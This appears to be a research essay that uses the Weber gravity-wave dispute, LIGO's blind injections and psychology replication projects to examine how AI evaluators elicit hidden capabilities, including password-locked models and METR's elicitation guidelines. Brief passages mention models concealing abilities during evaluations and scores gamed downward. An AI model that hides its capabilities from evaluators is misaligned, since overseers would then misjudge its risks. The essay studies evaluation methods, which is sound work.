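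In *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, Boyd follows Franklin in attributing the difference to the computer programs that searched the output. The critics used a linear algorithm, which tracks both the size and the timing of the bar's vibration. Weber preferred a nonlinear one, which tracks only the energy. Franklin reports that neither Weber nor his critics could detect the calibration pulses with the nonlinear algorithm.

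Weber accepted that the linear algorithm was better at finding short pulses. But the nonlinear one found more events in his data, so he concluded that real gravity waves must come in longer pulses than his critics assumed. He defended his method by changing his account of the waves, which is the kind of move proposition eight predicts. Other physicists could still test the new account, and Ronald Drever, who ran one of the rival detectors, looked for longer pulses and found none.

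Collins objects that calibration relies on an assumption that usually goes unnoticed, which is that the surrogate signal affects the instrument in nearly the same way as the unknown signal. Nobody would question this when calibrating a voltmeter with known voltages, but one gravity-wave researcher questioned it at the time for bar detectors. He argued that an electric pulse at one end of a bar was not equivalent to a wave acting on the whole bar, and he tried to calibrate his own detector with a small rotating bar, whose gravitational pull changed as it turned.

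Collins adds on his website that Weber could also have rejected gravitational surrogates, because the pull of a nearby moving mass is not a travelling wave. In Collins's view, Weber weakened his case by accepting electrical calibration. The electrical pulses could help end the dispute only because nearly everyone had agreed not to question them.

The assumption matters more for some parts of a detector than for others. A wave would first have to make the bar ring, and then the crystals, electronics and program would have to register the ringing. An electric pulse tests those later steps, provided that a wave would make the bar ring in a similar way, but it does not test how strongly a wave would drive the bar. However, if waves drove such bars much harder than theory predicted, they should have done so in the critics' detectors as well as in Weber's. Anyone who wanted to explain why only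 Weber saw the waves had to name some difference between the detectors or their analysis, and others could then check whether that difference mattered.

Weber suggested in 1970 that a bar might hold stored energy which a gravity wave could release, making the signal much larger. Franklin notes that Weber did not explain why this would not happen in his critics' bars. To test the idea, Drever's group spent two months putting pulses into their bar that were too weak to detect unless amplified, and none registered. They also sent in trains of five equal pulses, reasoning that the first would use up stored energy and so produce a larger signal than the last. They saw no significant change from one pulse to the next. A defender of Weber could still have claimed that only real gravity waves released the energy, but that would have been a much more specific claim than Weber's original one.

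Franklin concedes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that gravity waves are an unusual case. He argues that the surrogate is clearly adequate in most physics experiments, and that when there is doubt, physicists work hard to show that it is adequate.

### Franklin's reply

Franklin argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), an entry he now writes with the philosopher Slobodan Perovic, that physicists had good reasons to believe the critics without first assuming the answer. The critics had calibrated their detectors, exchanged data and programs, and confirmed one another's results. They had also run Weber's preferred algorithm on their own data and still found nothing, so their choice of program could not explain the failure.

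Others could identify errors in Weber's analysis without having a view on gravity waves. Garwin's letter gives the details. Weber's program divided the data into records of 1,000 intervals, each a tenth of a second long. If the first bar's output crossed the threshold in the first or last interval of a record, the program wrongly matched it with the next crossing in the second bar, whenever that came. David Douglass of the University of Rochester found the mistake in 1973. He showed that it had created nearly all the supposedly real matches on a tape covering four days.

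Weber's group made a second error when it compared one of his bars with Douglass's bar in Rochester. Weber had told meetings that the two bars produced more matching signals than expected by chance, with an excess of 2.6 standard deviations. Chance would produce an excess that large about once in 200 tries, and more often if an analyst tried several thresholds or delays. The group had assumed that both records used the same clock time, but one was in Eastern Daylight Time and the other in Greenwich Mean Time, so the matching signals were four hours apart. No gravity wave could have caused those matches. Weber had accidentally run a control experiment, and his method had still produced an apparent signal.

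Garwin also suspected that Weber's group chose thresholds that gave the result they wanted. Levine showed how much this could matter by using two streams of random numbers in place of the two bars. He cut the streams into 40 segments and tried three thresholds on each stream. For each segment, he kept whichever of the nine combinations produced the most matches at zero delay. He got 258 more matches than the 1,811 expected by chance, an excess of six standard deviations.

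Choosing the highest count gained Weber only about six matches per segment. Chance alone predicted about 45, and the count would often vary by six. But because he chose the highest count every time, the small gains added up. Keeping only the best of many elicitation runs carries the same risk.

Garwin's last argument was that Weber's signal was too concentrated in time. A filter in Weber's equipment should have spread a real pulse over several tenth-of-a-second intervals, but all the excess fell in one interval. Garwin concluded that the data could not have come from gravity waves, even if such waves were striking the bars.

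Weber answered some of these criticisms. He said that the program error affected one tape, that two other laboratories had made larger errors with the same tape, and that the corrected rate was still eight events a day. He had never published the Rochester result as a discovery, and he said that the corrected data gave a larger excess at zero delay. He wrote that computing errors mattered to the "politics" of his experiment but not to its physics.

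In 1976 Weber published results for a range of thresholds. The excess was 2.1 standard deviations at the lowest threshold, which had about 10,000 accidental matches, and 3.0 at the highest, which had 62. It was above 4 at some thresholds in between. In a 1977 letter, he explained that he had stopped taking part directly in the data analysis in 1972, and that his group sometimes added false signals to the data to check that it could detect them.

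Nobody replied in print to the threshold results, Weber's best defence against the charge of selection, because physicists had already stopped believing him. Franklin found only seven citations of the two publications in the next few years, apart from Weber's own, and none was very positive. He suggests that another physicist could perhaps have checked the claim only by reanalysing Weber's data.

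### Trust as evidence

Collins and Franklin also disagree about how the argument ended. Collins says that the critics' results were ambiguous when published, because a physicist who saw nothing could conclude either that there were no waves or that he lacked the skill to detect them. Garwin was the first to state in print, without hedging, that Weber was wrong, and others then did the same. A member of Garwin's group told Collins that an ordinary paper reporting a failure to find waves "would have just sunk without trace". Franklin thinks that the negative results would have prevailed anyway.

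Collins's and Franklin's evidence is partly compatible. Collins relied largely on interviews from the time, which are a good guide to how uncertain people felt and what made them speak out. The published work Franklin relied on is a better guide to the reasons they could give. Neither source can show what would have happened without Garwin.

*Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) looks for common ground between the two. It accepts that the experimental evidence alone may not have settled the question, but argues that physicists also had reasons to trust some experimenters more than others, and that such social facts can count as evidence.

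Some items on Collins's list, such as a record of past failures or experience of working with someone, help a physicist judge whether a new result is likely to be sound, while nationality helps very little. Weber's clock error gave others a reason to expect more mistakes in the parts of his work they could not inspect, though it did not show that his other data were wrong. Donald trusted Checkhov for a similar reason, having watched Checkhov's predictions come true in the laboratory.

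In their 2016 paper, Franklin and Collins agree that social factors play some part in how scientists accept results. Collins also accepts that criteria such as calibration are necessary to establish a new phenomenon, but denies that they are sufficient in a deep dispute. This is a considerable retreat from the claim that no other indicators can be found.

Franklin's reasons are strong evidence that Weber had not detected gravity waves. They are weaker evidence about how sensitive the six other experiments were, because a bug in Weber's program has no bearing on Garwin's bar. Similarly, in elicitation, showing that a model's reported success was an accident does not show that an evaluator who found no ability searched well.

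Even calibration may not be as independent of the result as Franklin first suggested. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, studied how physicists calibrated this particle accelerator near Geneva. They measured the mass of a particle called the top quark, used the value to improve the calibration, then measured the mass again. Calibration and measurement were closely connected, but Perovic denies that this led to the experimenter's regress.

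Boyd agrees, and points out that during the first phase the physicists calibrated only with data from the Tevatron, an older accelerator in the United States. This gave them an independent value to start from, and they could then use each improved measurement to prepare the next. The physicists who built bar detectors in the 1970s had no earlier detection to start from. An evaluator who adjusts a harness in response to a model's scores needs a similar starting point, such as a task that people already know the model can do.

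Calibration can also rest on facts that everyone in a dispute accepts. *Calibrating Chromatography* (2022) describes how Mikhail Tswett defended his method of analysing chlorophyll in the early twentieth century. He had no standard calibration test and no theory to support the method, but he could appeal to facts other chemists already accepted about the materials.

### LIGO's blind injections

Weber's critics did not conclude that gravity waves were absent. Several called for more sensitive detectors, and physicists eventually built LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, whose two American sites use lasers to compare the lengths of four-kilometre arms. *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (Collins, 2018) reports that in the decades before LIGO detected gravity waves, physicists using detectors more sensitive than Weber's claimed about half a dozen times to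 have seen them. All of these claims were fiercely disputed and rejected.

LIGO and its European partner Virgo tested their scientists as well as their instruments by letting a few members secretly add false signals to the data, a practice known as blind injection. The analysts knew there might be none, one or several, and the answer stayed in a sealed "envelope" until they had finished. Collins (2011) describes one case, the Equinox Event, in which hundreds of scientists tried to decide what to say about a possible signal, knowing it might be fake.

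On 16 September 2010, the detectors picked up what looked like two very dense stars or black holes spiralling into each other. The signal seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so the scientists called it the Big Dog. They alerted astronomers, who turned telescopes towards that part of the sky. According to LIGO's account, teams spent the following months searching for faults in the instruments, calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years, and wrote a paper announcing a discovery. A separate committee checked the work, and the members voted unanimously that it was good enough to publish.

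On 14 March 2011, the researchers opened the envelope and learned that the signal was a planted test. They had detected it but had taken it for two black holes, whereas the injection team had meant to simulate a black hole and a neutron star in a different part of the sky. Within hours, the researchers traced the discrepancy to the injection itself. The injection team had used old software with an outdated model of the signal and a wrong sign in the data for one detector. Once the researchers accounted for those errors, their analysis gave the right answers.

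A surrogate can therefore be faulty even when experts make it with great care. The scientists could discover this fault because the injection team knew what it had meant to inject.

The Big Dog tested the first alert, the statistics, the search for other explanations and the decision to publish, which is far more than a pulse in an aluminium bar could test. The analysts did not know the answer, so they could not adjust their methods until they reached it, as Levine had done with his random numbers. But the signal was fairly strong, so finding it was little evidence that the team would find a weak one. It also did not show how often they would mistake noise for a wave. Measuring that would take long stretches of data with nothing added. GWOSC's *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections*, the official list for that run of the detectors, gives only six blind injections and tests of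 the procedure for this type of signal. LIGO also trained its scientists and tested its searches with many simulated signals that were not secret.

Collins argues that the scientists still needed social agreement to interpret the injected data, because their analysis depended on assumptions that no calculation could prove. Even if he is right, they learned whether they had agreed on the right answer when they opened the envelope. Nobody could check the events that Weber reported in 1969 against a known answer.

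LIGO detected a gravitational wave on 14 September 2015. Physicists already had strong indirect evidence of such waves from a pair of stars whose orbit was shrinking at the rate Einstein's theory predicted. Elder (2024), in *On the “Direct Detection” of Gravitational Waves*, separates what scientists must know about their detector from what they must know about the source. They can disturb the detector and see how it responds, but they cannot do that to a pair of distant black holes. They can simulate signals from the source, but the accuracy of those signals depends on the theory used to produce them. After the Big Dog, a simulated signal secretly added to the detectors in 2010, LIGO warned that the first real wave might look quite different.

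Collins writes that since 2015, physicists have been able to judge the competence of a gravity-wave experiment by its outcome. Weber's critics in the 1970s were right that he had not detected gravity waves. But physicists now accept that the waves exist, so anyone who took the critics' results to mean that there were none would have been wrong. The critics' detectors could rule out only waves strong enough for them to detect.

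Evaluators of AI models can borrow much of LIGO's method by planting an ability in a model, or hiding one it already has, and asking an elicitor to find it without saying what it is. As with password-locked models, the resulting estimate of d holds only for abilities like those planted or hidden. To apply it to an ability that arose in ordinary training, or one that a model conceals during evaluations, evaluators have to argue that the ability is similar enough. Drever's tests suggest how to strengthen that argument. Evaluators can identify a way in which the real ability might differ from the planted one, build that difference into a new test, and see whether the elicitor still succeeds.

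## Replications run with and without the original experts

Physicists can check a gravity-wave detector by sending a pulse of known energy into it, but psychologists who try to repeat someone else's finding rarely have such a test. When they fail, the original researchers often reply that the replicators lacked skill or missed a detail that specialists know about. Two large projects tested this explanation by keeping the finding the same, varying how much help replicators had from experts, and comparing the results.

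### Thoughts of death in 21 laboratories

Many Labs 4 tested a prediction of terror management theory, the idea that people have psychological defences against the knowledge that they will die. One defence is to hold more tightly to their own culture. In a 1994 study, some Americans thought about their own death and others thought about watching television. The first group more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one.

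For *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019) wanted a finding that had strong support but was also thought to need "tricks of the trade". They randomly assigned 21 American laboratories to two groups. The in-house laboratories knew which study to replicate but could not ask experts for advice, so they designed their own versions from the published method. The author-advised laboratories all followed one procedure, which included changes and informal tips from long exchanges with several of the original authors.

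Neither group reproduced the effect. In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues give the published estimate and their own estimates from the same project. The effects in the table are in standard deviations.

| Data included | Laboratories | Participants | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published main analysis | 17 | about 1,550 | 0.07 (−0.03 to 0.17) |
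| All complete data | 21 | 2,211 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) |
| Larger author-advised laboratories only | 7 | 699 | 0.08 (−0.12 to 0.28) |

Nine of the 21 laboratories, with about 800 participants, were author-advised. The last two rows imply an average of roughly −0.02, weighted by number of participants, for everyone outside the seven larger author-advised laboratories. Nearly all of these participants were in the in-house group. The gap of 0.1 between the two groups is small compared with the uncertainty in either.

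Expert advice may still be useful. If the effect does not exist, both groups will fail to find it, however good the advice is. Klein and colleagues call this "the worst possible outcome" for their question about expertise, which the project left unanswered.

### The argument over who should count

Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Tom Pyszczynski (a co-author of the 1994 study) objected that the project had departed from its preregistration, the analysis plan that researchers record publicly in advance. They read the plan as requiring at least 40 people in each condition, or 80 per laboratory. When they dropped the smaller laboratories, they found a significant effect in the predicted direction.

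The version Klein's team published in 2022 did not adopt this rule. It excluded laboratories with 60 or fewer participants, as well as 566 people whom some in-house laboratories had tested before the preregistration date. Hoogeveen and colleagues considered this second exclusion wasteful and unnecessary.

They then calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than another, for each of the 45 distinct datasets that the disputed rules could produce. When all complete data were included, the results were about ten times as probable if there was no effect as if every laboratory had the same positive effect. Only two of the 45 datasets favoured an effect, by factors of 1.5 and 1.7, and each used fewer than half of the participants.

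The results from the critics' own selection were largely inconclusive. Among the seven larger author-advised laboratories, the estimate rose from 0.08 for all participants to 0.18 for white, American-born participants who identified strongly with American culture. The original authors had said that the effect might appear only in such people. But only 225 participants, a tenth of the sample, met all these conditions, and the interval ran from −0.12 to 0.49. An effect confined to this group remains possible, but finding it would take a new, larger study.

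Another objection concerned timing. The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's election, and at least one original author said they would not run the study then. Klein and colleagues took steps to address this but do not claim that the original authors endorsed the result.

An objection of this kind deserves more weight if someone makes it before seeing the data, because a defender of the original finding can nearly always find some difference between two groups of people afterwards. *Are we truly special and unique?* reports a failed replication of a related finding in Spain. After the replication failed, reviewers of the paper suggested that Spaniards might care less than Americans about being unique, or might fear death less. The replicators thought these explanations unlikely but could not rule them out.

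Replicators can narrow down why a replication failed by testing the steps of an experiment separately. In *Registered Replication Report* (2025), 22 laboratories in 11 countries repeated a different study from the same theory, with 3,447 participants. They succeeded in bringing death-related thoughts to mind, more so when they measured the thoughts without a delay. The first step in the theory can therefore work in many laboratories, which makes a general lack of skill among replicators a less likely reason for the failure of Many Labs 4. It does not show that the first step worked in the 21 laboratories of Many Labs 4. FORRT, an organisation that promotes open and reproducible research, suggests that replicators state in advance which such checks must succeed before the main result counts.

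### Ten disputed protocols, tried again

Many Labs 5 followed up on failed replications whose designs experts had already criticised. In 2015, the Reproducibility Project: Psychology reported that it had repeated 100 studies and succeeded in replicating 36 of the 97 with positive original results. For 11 studies, the original authors had raised concerns about the design that the replicators did not resolve before collecting data. Only one of these 11 replications succeeded, and critics of the project said the unresolved concerns were a likely reason for the failures.

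*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) repeated ten of the 11 studies in two forms. One used the earlier protocol. For the other, the team revised the protocol to address the concerns, sent it to expert reviewers, often the original researchers, and kept revising it until the journal accepted it. The project included 59 sites and 13,955 people, with a median of about 1,280 people per finding, compared with a median of 76 in the original studies.

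The table gives effect sizes for all ten findings together and for three of them. Effect sizes are correlations (r), where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Finding | Original | Earlier protocol | Revised protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all ten | .37 | .04 | .05 |
| People are readier to reconcile once their psychological needs are met | .27 | .02 | .09 |
| People offer more to happy negotiating partners than to angry ones | .38 | .06 | .23 |
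| Asking people to respond without bias weakens the link between their implicit and explicit racial attitudes | .35 | .05 | −.16 |

Across the ten findings, expert review raised the correlation by an average of .002 or .014, depending on the method of analysis. The upper bounds of the 95% intervals were .04 and .05. The median correlation was .33 lower under the earlier protocols than in the original studies, so a lack of expert review explains little of the drop, at least for these findings and these experts.

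The revisions were often substantial. For the study of reconciliation, the team tested material on undergraduates and then replaced a story about an employee's honeymoon with one about a student losing a place to live. This was the clearest improvement in the project, though with ten comparisons it could have happened by chance, and the new effect was still 67% smaller than the original. For the study of racial attitudes, the earlier protocol was run in Italian in Italy and the revised one in English in the United States, and the result moved in the wrong direction.

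Two of the ten revised protocols gave statistically significant results, while none of the earlier protocols reproduced an effect. A defender of the original findings could cite this, but Ebersole and colleagues reply that counting significant results does not test whether the protocols differ. When they tested the difference directly for those two findings, only the reconciliation study had a significantly larger effect with the revised protocol. If the original effect sizes had been right, about nine of the ten results should have been significant with either protocol.

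They acknowledge other limits. The earlier protocols had already been prepared carefully, with the original materials and some informal review, so the project measured the effect of further review rather than the general value of expertise. Studies whose authors object to a replication may also be unusually fragile. And as in Many Labs 4, researchers can't use a finding that no one can reproduce to test whether better methods help.

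The project also asked psychologists to bet on the results. The 31 who traded expected about three successes in ten with either kind of protocol, and their bets on individual studies had almost no correlation with the outcomes (.07). This is weak evidence because the market was so small. By contrast, Checkhov, the Moscow physicist, could predict which changes would make Glasgow's sapphire readings worse. Nobody in Many Labs 5 showed that kind of control over the ten effects.

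### Two laboratories and one piece of tissue

Hidden know-how sometimes explains a failed replication. Two laboratories, in Berkeley and Boston, were separating cells from human breast tissue with machines that sort cells by their fluorescent labels. They kept getting different results from what they believed was the same procedure. In *Sorting Out the FACS* (2014), Hines and colleagues report that the results agreed only after members of both laboratories worked side by side. They then saw that one laboratory stirred the tissue vigorously while enzymes broke it down and the other rocked it gently, a difference neither had thought worth mentioning.

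The two laboratories found a specific difference in their methods, and when they removed it, the disagreement disappeared. They did not need to know beforehand which result was correct. This is better evidence than a general claim that the other side lacks skill, because anyone with the tissue and the equipment can try both mixing methods.

It also exposes a weakness in the Many Labs projects, which both passed on expertise mostly in writing, as a protocol or a set of tips. If the scientists in Berkeley and Boston had reviewed each other's protocols, they might well have approved them, since neither protocol mentioned the detail that mattered. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not have captured the fine-grained expertise they wanted to study. In a stronger test, the original researchers would have run sessions themselves, in the same building and the same weeks as the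 newcomers, with participants randomly assigned to either group of researchers.

How much this weakens the two projects depends on how much of the required skill is manual. Someone who digests tissue makes many small physical choices that affect the cells, while someone who gives students a questionnaire about death makes fewer, and several Many Labs 5 protocols ran online with no experimenter in the room. For those studies, the relevant expertise would lie in choosing materials and participants, which reviewers can judge from a document.

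Another way to find out how much an article omits is to have several laboratories repeat its experiment independently. *Two years into the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative* describes a biomedical project in which three laboratories each write their own protocol for the same experiment, using only the published article and filling any gaps as they think best. If their results differ widely, the gaps probably matter. If their results agree with each other but not with the original, differences in how they filled the gaps are less likely to explain the mismatch, though all three may have missed the same thing.

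### Disputes over what the effect is

Some failed replications lead researchers to revise a claim rather than reject it. *Why Replication Is Overrated* (Feest, 2019) gives the Mozart effect as an example. In 1993, Frances Rauscher and two colleagues reported that people did better at spatial reasoning after listening to a Mozart sonata for two pianos. Others failed to reproduce this, but they had measured spatial reasoning with different tests. Rauscher then conceded that the effect was limited to the kind of reasoning measured by her own test, which was part of the Stanford-Binet intelligence test. Another critic, Christopher Chabris, suggested that the music worked by being cheerful and improving people's mood, in which case the effect was not specific to Mozart.

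Feest, a philosopher of science, concludes that the dispute was mainly about the scope of the effect and only secondarily about whether Rauscher had found one. To say that a second experiment repeats the first, a researcher must assume that the differences between them do not matter. If the effect depends on the music's pace, a fast piece by another composer is a fair replication, but a slow piece by Mozart is not. Repeating the original exactly would not help decide whether pace matters. Feest thinks researchers make progress by testing such assumptions one at a time.

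This puts her between Collins and Franklin, who disagreed over whether physicists had good reasons, apart from the result, to reject Weber's claim to have detected gravity waves. Like Collins, she holds that nobody can judge whether an experiment is a competent repetition without making assumptions about the thing under study. But she thinks experiments can test those assumptions, which is closer to Franklin's view that scientists can find errors by ordinary means.

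Her reading is risky because a researcher can narrow a claim after each failure until no test could count against it. Weber made a similar move when he retreated to longer pulses, but Ronald Drever could test that claim. Others could also test Rauscher's narrower claim, and Feest describes the Mozart effect as by now largely debunked.

Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026), in *Replication after Collins*, observed current replication projects in psychology and compared them with the studies of the 1970s and 1980s. They too found negotiation and tacit knowledge, but they stress how much the work makes researchers reflect on what should count as the same experiment and the same result. They describe replicators as ethnographers of their own science. Such reflection can reveal an unstated assumption so that someone can test it, but it does not by itself show which side of a dispute is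 right.

### Babies who may or may not understand

Research on infants comes closest to the elicitor's problem, because researchers there also try to determine whether someone has an ability that their method may have missed. Lavelle's *Growth From Uncertainty* examines attempts to repeat a 2007 study by Victoria Southgate and colleagues. Two-year-olds watched a video in which a puppet moved a ball while an actor was not looking. The experimenters recorded whether the children looked first at the place where the actor should reach, given her outdated belief. Of 20 children, 17 did. Most children under about four fail when an adult simply asks them where someone with an outdated belief will reach.

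When two researchers later collected published and unpublished attempts at replication, only five of the 20 researchers who replied had succeeded. Supporters of the early ability answered that more than 30 other reports, using 11 methods, supported their view. Others said that nobody could yet tell who was right. Lavelle notes that people tended to blame the method or doubt the ability depending on the theory they already held. A believer and a sceptic who see the same AI model fail disagree in much the same way.

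The study included a check on the method. Before the main test, each child saw the puppet put the ball in a box while the actor watched, and then saw the actor reach into that box. The experimenters excluded children who had not learned to look in the right place before the reach. One later team using the same videos excluded 28 of 48 children at this stage, while another excluded 4%. Nobody knows why the rates differ so much. This unexplained difference shows, without any assumption about false beliefs, that researchers did not understand their instrument well. Passing the check proves less than failing it, since a child who can follow a simple reach may still lose track of a longer story.

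### The same experiment with elicitors

To apply the Many Labs design to AI, organisers would hold the model fixed and vary the elicitor. Every team would get the same version of the model, the same tasks and scoring, and the same budget of time and computing. The organisers would assign teams of similar general ability at random to three conditions:

- written guidance only
- the same guidance, plus written comments on their plans from an elicitor who has succeeded at similar tasks
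- the same guidance, plus a week of work beside that elicitor

The difference between the first two groups would show what expert review adds, which Many Labs 5 also tested. Comparing the last two would show how much know-how can be passed on only through contact with the experts, which neither Many Labs project measured.

To avoid the problem Many Labs 4 had, the organisers would need to include at least one ability that they know is present. Each team could test two models without knowing which was which. One would have an ability that the organisers had hidden, as in a password-locked model, and the other would be the model whose ability is in question. Suppose the teams with only written guidance find the hidden ability four times in ten, and those who worked beside the expert find it nine times in ten. If no team then finds the ability in the second model, the failures of the expert-trained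 teams should be much stronger evidence that it is absent. If no team finds even the hidden ability, the failures on the second model are very weak evidence.

Evaluators have some advantages over psychologists. They can give every team an identical copy of the model, whereas Klein and colleagues could not repeat their study with the same people in a different political year. And if one team gets the model to pass a task that is hard to pass by luck, that shows the model has the ability, and everyone can then look for what the other teams missed.

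### What remains possible after the experts fail

Lakens (2022), in *Collaborative Author Involved Replication Studies*, argues that a failed replication is most informative when the original researchers have approved the design beforehand, because they cannot easily blame a detail they had the chance to correct. In one example, a project that Lakens took part in tested the claim that people respond faster when they move a hand in the direction a sentence describes. The original authors helped decide in advance that a difference below 50 milliseconds would not fit their theory. The results, from 1,278 people, were close to zero. Another project found an effect of 0.06 standard deviations for ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. The interval, from −0.02 to 0.14, excludes the effect of 0.3 that its organisers had considered reasonable to expect.

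Such studies show that an effect is too small to matter under the conditions tested, and that the people who know most about it cannot currently produce it. Lakens accepts that they never show the effect to be exactly zero. This may be enough reason to stop pursuing a psychological theory, but a safety decision needs stronger evidence, because a user with a better method next year could still bring out a dangerous ability.

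The statistics used in these replications also transfer poorly to AI evaluations. Testing more people narrows the interval around an average effect, but running a model more times doesn't show what it could do with prompts and harnesses that nobody has tried.

Adding more experts helps only to the extent that they would fail for different reasons. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has some ability, and that each expert team would find it half the time if it were there. If the teams' chances of missing it are independent, ten failures lower the probability that the model has the ability to about 0.04%. But experts read the same papers and learn from one another. If there is also a 20% chance that all the teams share a blind spot that hides this ability, ten failures lower the probability only to about 8%, and a thousand more teams with the same training would barely lower it further.

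## Written elicitation guidelines and the case for relying on them

Organisations that test AI models have tried to write down how to elicit capabilities well, much as psychologists wrote protocols for laboratories repeating their experiments. Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build a TEA laser from written instructions alone, but people who tried could see that they had failed. An elicitor who follows a guide and gets a low score can't tell whether the guide left something out.

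In *Intelligence Testing*, an interview from the time of GPT-4, the Anthropic researchers Sam Bowman and Nicholas Schiefer were asked how confident they could be that a capability was absent after a team had spent a long time looking for it. Bowman answered, "Not very." Schiefer said that elicitors relied on intuition that was probably specific to their own set-up, and that he prompted GPT-4 quite differently from Anthropic's Claude. The people who knew best how to get results from a company's model worked there, but an auditor should not be too close to the company it audits. Good written guidelines would ease this problem by letting an outsider elicit a model's capabilities well without having worked at the company.

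### METR's 2024 guidelines

METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, published detailed elicitation guidelines in 2024. It wanted to estimate what people could get from a model with a moderate amount of further work, without requiring the evaluator to do all of that work first. Under the guidelines, the evaluator fixes whatever is easy to fix and then decides how to interpret the remaining failures.

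The evaluator first trains the model to follow instructions and use tools, and gives it a command line, room to reason and a way to keep track of long tasks. If the new model is noticeably worse at these basics than older models, something has gone wrong. An evaluator who has several versions of the model or the harness uses whichever scores highest.

METR also divides the tasks into a development suite and a test suite. The evaluator experiments on the development suite and takes the final score from the test suite. Without this division, an evaluator could keep adjusting the prompt until it suited the tasks being scored, and the score would be weak evidence of how the model performs on other tasks.

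Next, the evaluator reads through the failures and sorts them.

| Kind of failure | What it means | Example | What happens on the test suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix would work on nearly all tasks | A bug cuts off part of the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | The evaluator fixes the problem and reruns the task, or counts the run as a success |
| Real | There is no obvious fix, and the model may not be able to learn the skill easily | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | The failure stands if the evaluator has already tried to fix such problems on the development suite |
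| Tradeoff | An easy fix for this task might do harm on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of its budget | The evaluator treats it as spurious, or lets it stand after trying to fix such problems on the development suite |

The evaluator can stop work on the development suite after dealing with all the spurious failures and every other major type of failure. If new causes of failure keep appearing, the evaluator can stop after dealing with the five most important. This makes the work manageable, but it allows an evaluator to stop while the score is still rising.

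### Deciding which failures are spurious

An evaluator who calls a failure spurious is predicting that the model could do better after a small fix. METR suggests looking for mistakes that an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject could spot and correct, and that recur in the same direction. For example, a model that always underestimates how hard a task is probably has a bad habit, while one that overestimates and underestimates equally often may be unable to judge difficulty.

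An evaluator can look for these signs without knowing whether the model has the disputed ability, so the signs offer a partial way out of the experimenter's regress. But they don't show that the model would succeed once someone corrected the mistake. A model that refuses a task at the first step might have failed at the fifth. An evaluator can find out by removing the refusal and rerunning the task, but not by counting the run as a success, as METR allows.

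Some distinctions in the guidelines depend on what the model knew or could have done. If a model gives up on a whole task with plenty of budget left, METR calls the failure spurious, but if it gives up too easily on one approach, METR classes it as a tradeoff. A plan that takes too long is spurious if the model could have known that it would. Someone reading the transcript has to guess whether the model stopped out of habit or because it had no better idea. Even a "real" failure may not be a limit of the model, since METR includes failures that a better harness would prevent but that would take a lot of work to fix.

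These judgements can change a result considerably. Suppose a model passes 10 of 40 test tasks, gives up on 12 and fails the other 18 in ways nobody knows how to fix. An evaluator who thinks it gave up out of habit may count those 12 as successes and report 55%, while one who thinks it was stuck will report 25%. Like the believer and the sceptic, they disagree about the failed attempts because they already disagree about the model.

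METR limited this discretion mainly by preventing evaluators from using it to lower the score. If the score falls significantly after an evaluator excludes or reruns some tasks, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. A third party can read the failed runs and check that each has an acceptable explanation. An evaluator needs specific evidence, such as long passages copied word for word, to throw out a success because the model had memorised the answer. These rules make sense if the main worry is that a developer wants its model to look less capable than it is. However, METR acknowledged in its guide to these evaluations that evaluators may overestimate a model by wrongly treating failures as spurious.

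METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation using this method or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave differently. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only." It proposed checking the whole procedure on a reference model such as GPT-4, but had not yet set the score that evaluators should expect. It also suggested, but did not require, a trial on a password-locked model. Evaluators therefore had no estimate of how well the procedure draws out a model's capabilities.

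### What METR does now

METR now reports a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a shorter version of the 2024 procedure. Staff try the model on a small development set, choose a harness and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set, look for cheating and check that it had a large enough budget. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks. The description includes no fine-tuning, which the 2024 guidelines treated as part of the minimum.

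How evaluators sort failures still affects the results. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the model did not have. Excluding them raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this "a highly biased procedure" because staff had looked for problems only in failed runs, so any success that depended on a faulty task stayed in the results. But excluding the same tasks raised the older GPT-5's time horizon by the same proportion, about 28%, so the comparison between the two models was more reliable than either figure alone.

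METR (2026) found that neither Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code nor GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex did significantly better than in METR's usual harness. METR ran the test because some people suspected that it was underestimating models by using simpler harnesses than the ones companies build for their own products. When METR repeatedly resampled the results to allow for chance, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times the budget in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

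When harnesses built by different organisations give similar results, that is evidence that none of them has a gross fault. It is weaker evidence that no harness could do much better, because these harnesses have a lot in common. METR thought that a few changes, such as telling the model not to give up early, might moderately improve results in the companies' harnesses.

Harnesses have made some difference in other tests. When METR (2026) moved its evaluations to new software, two of the five models compared did significantly worse on the old tasks. The time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78. On a newer set of tasks, however, o3 scored about the same with either software (116 and 119 minutes). In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR a written guide to setting up Codex for the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, though that measurement remained unsettled (METR, 2026).

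### The UK checklist and its international successor

The UK's AI Security Institute published its elicitation protocol in July 2025, after standardising how its own teams ran elicitation experiments. Part of the protocol is ordinary experimental method. Researchers establish a baseline, decide on their type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep the data for tuning separate from the data for the final test. They also report failures to their colleagues so that nobody repeats them.

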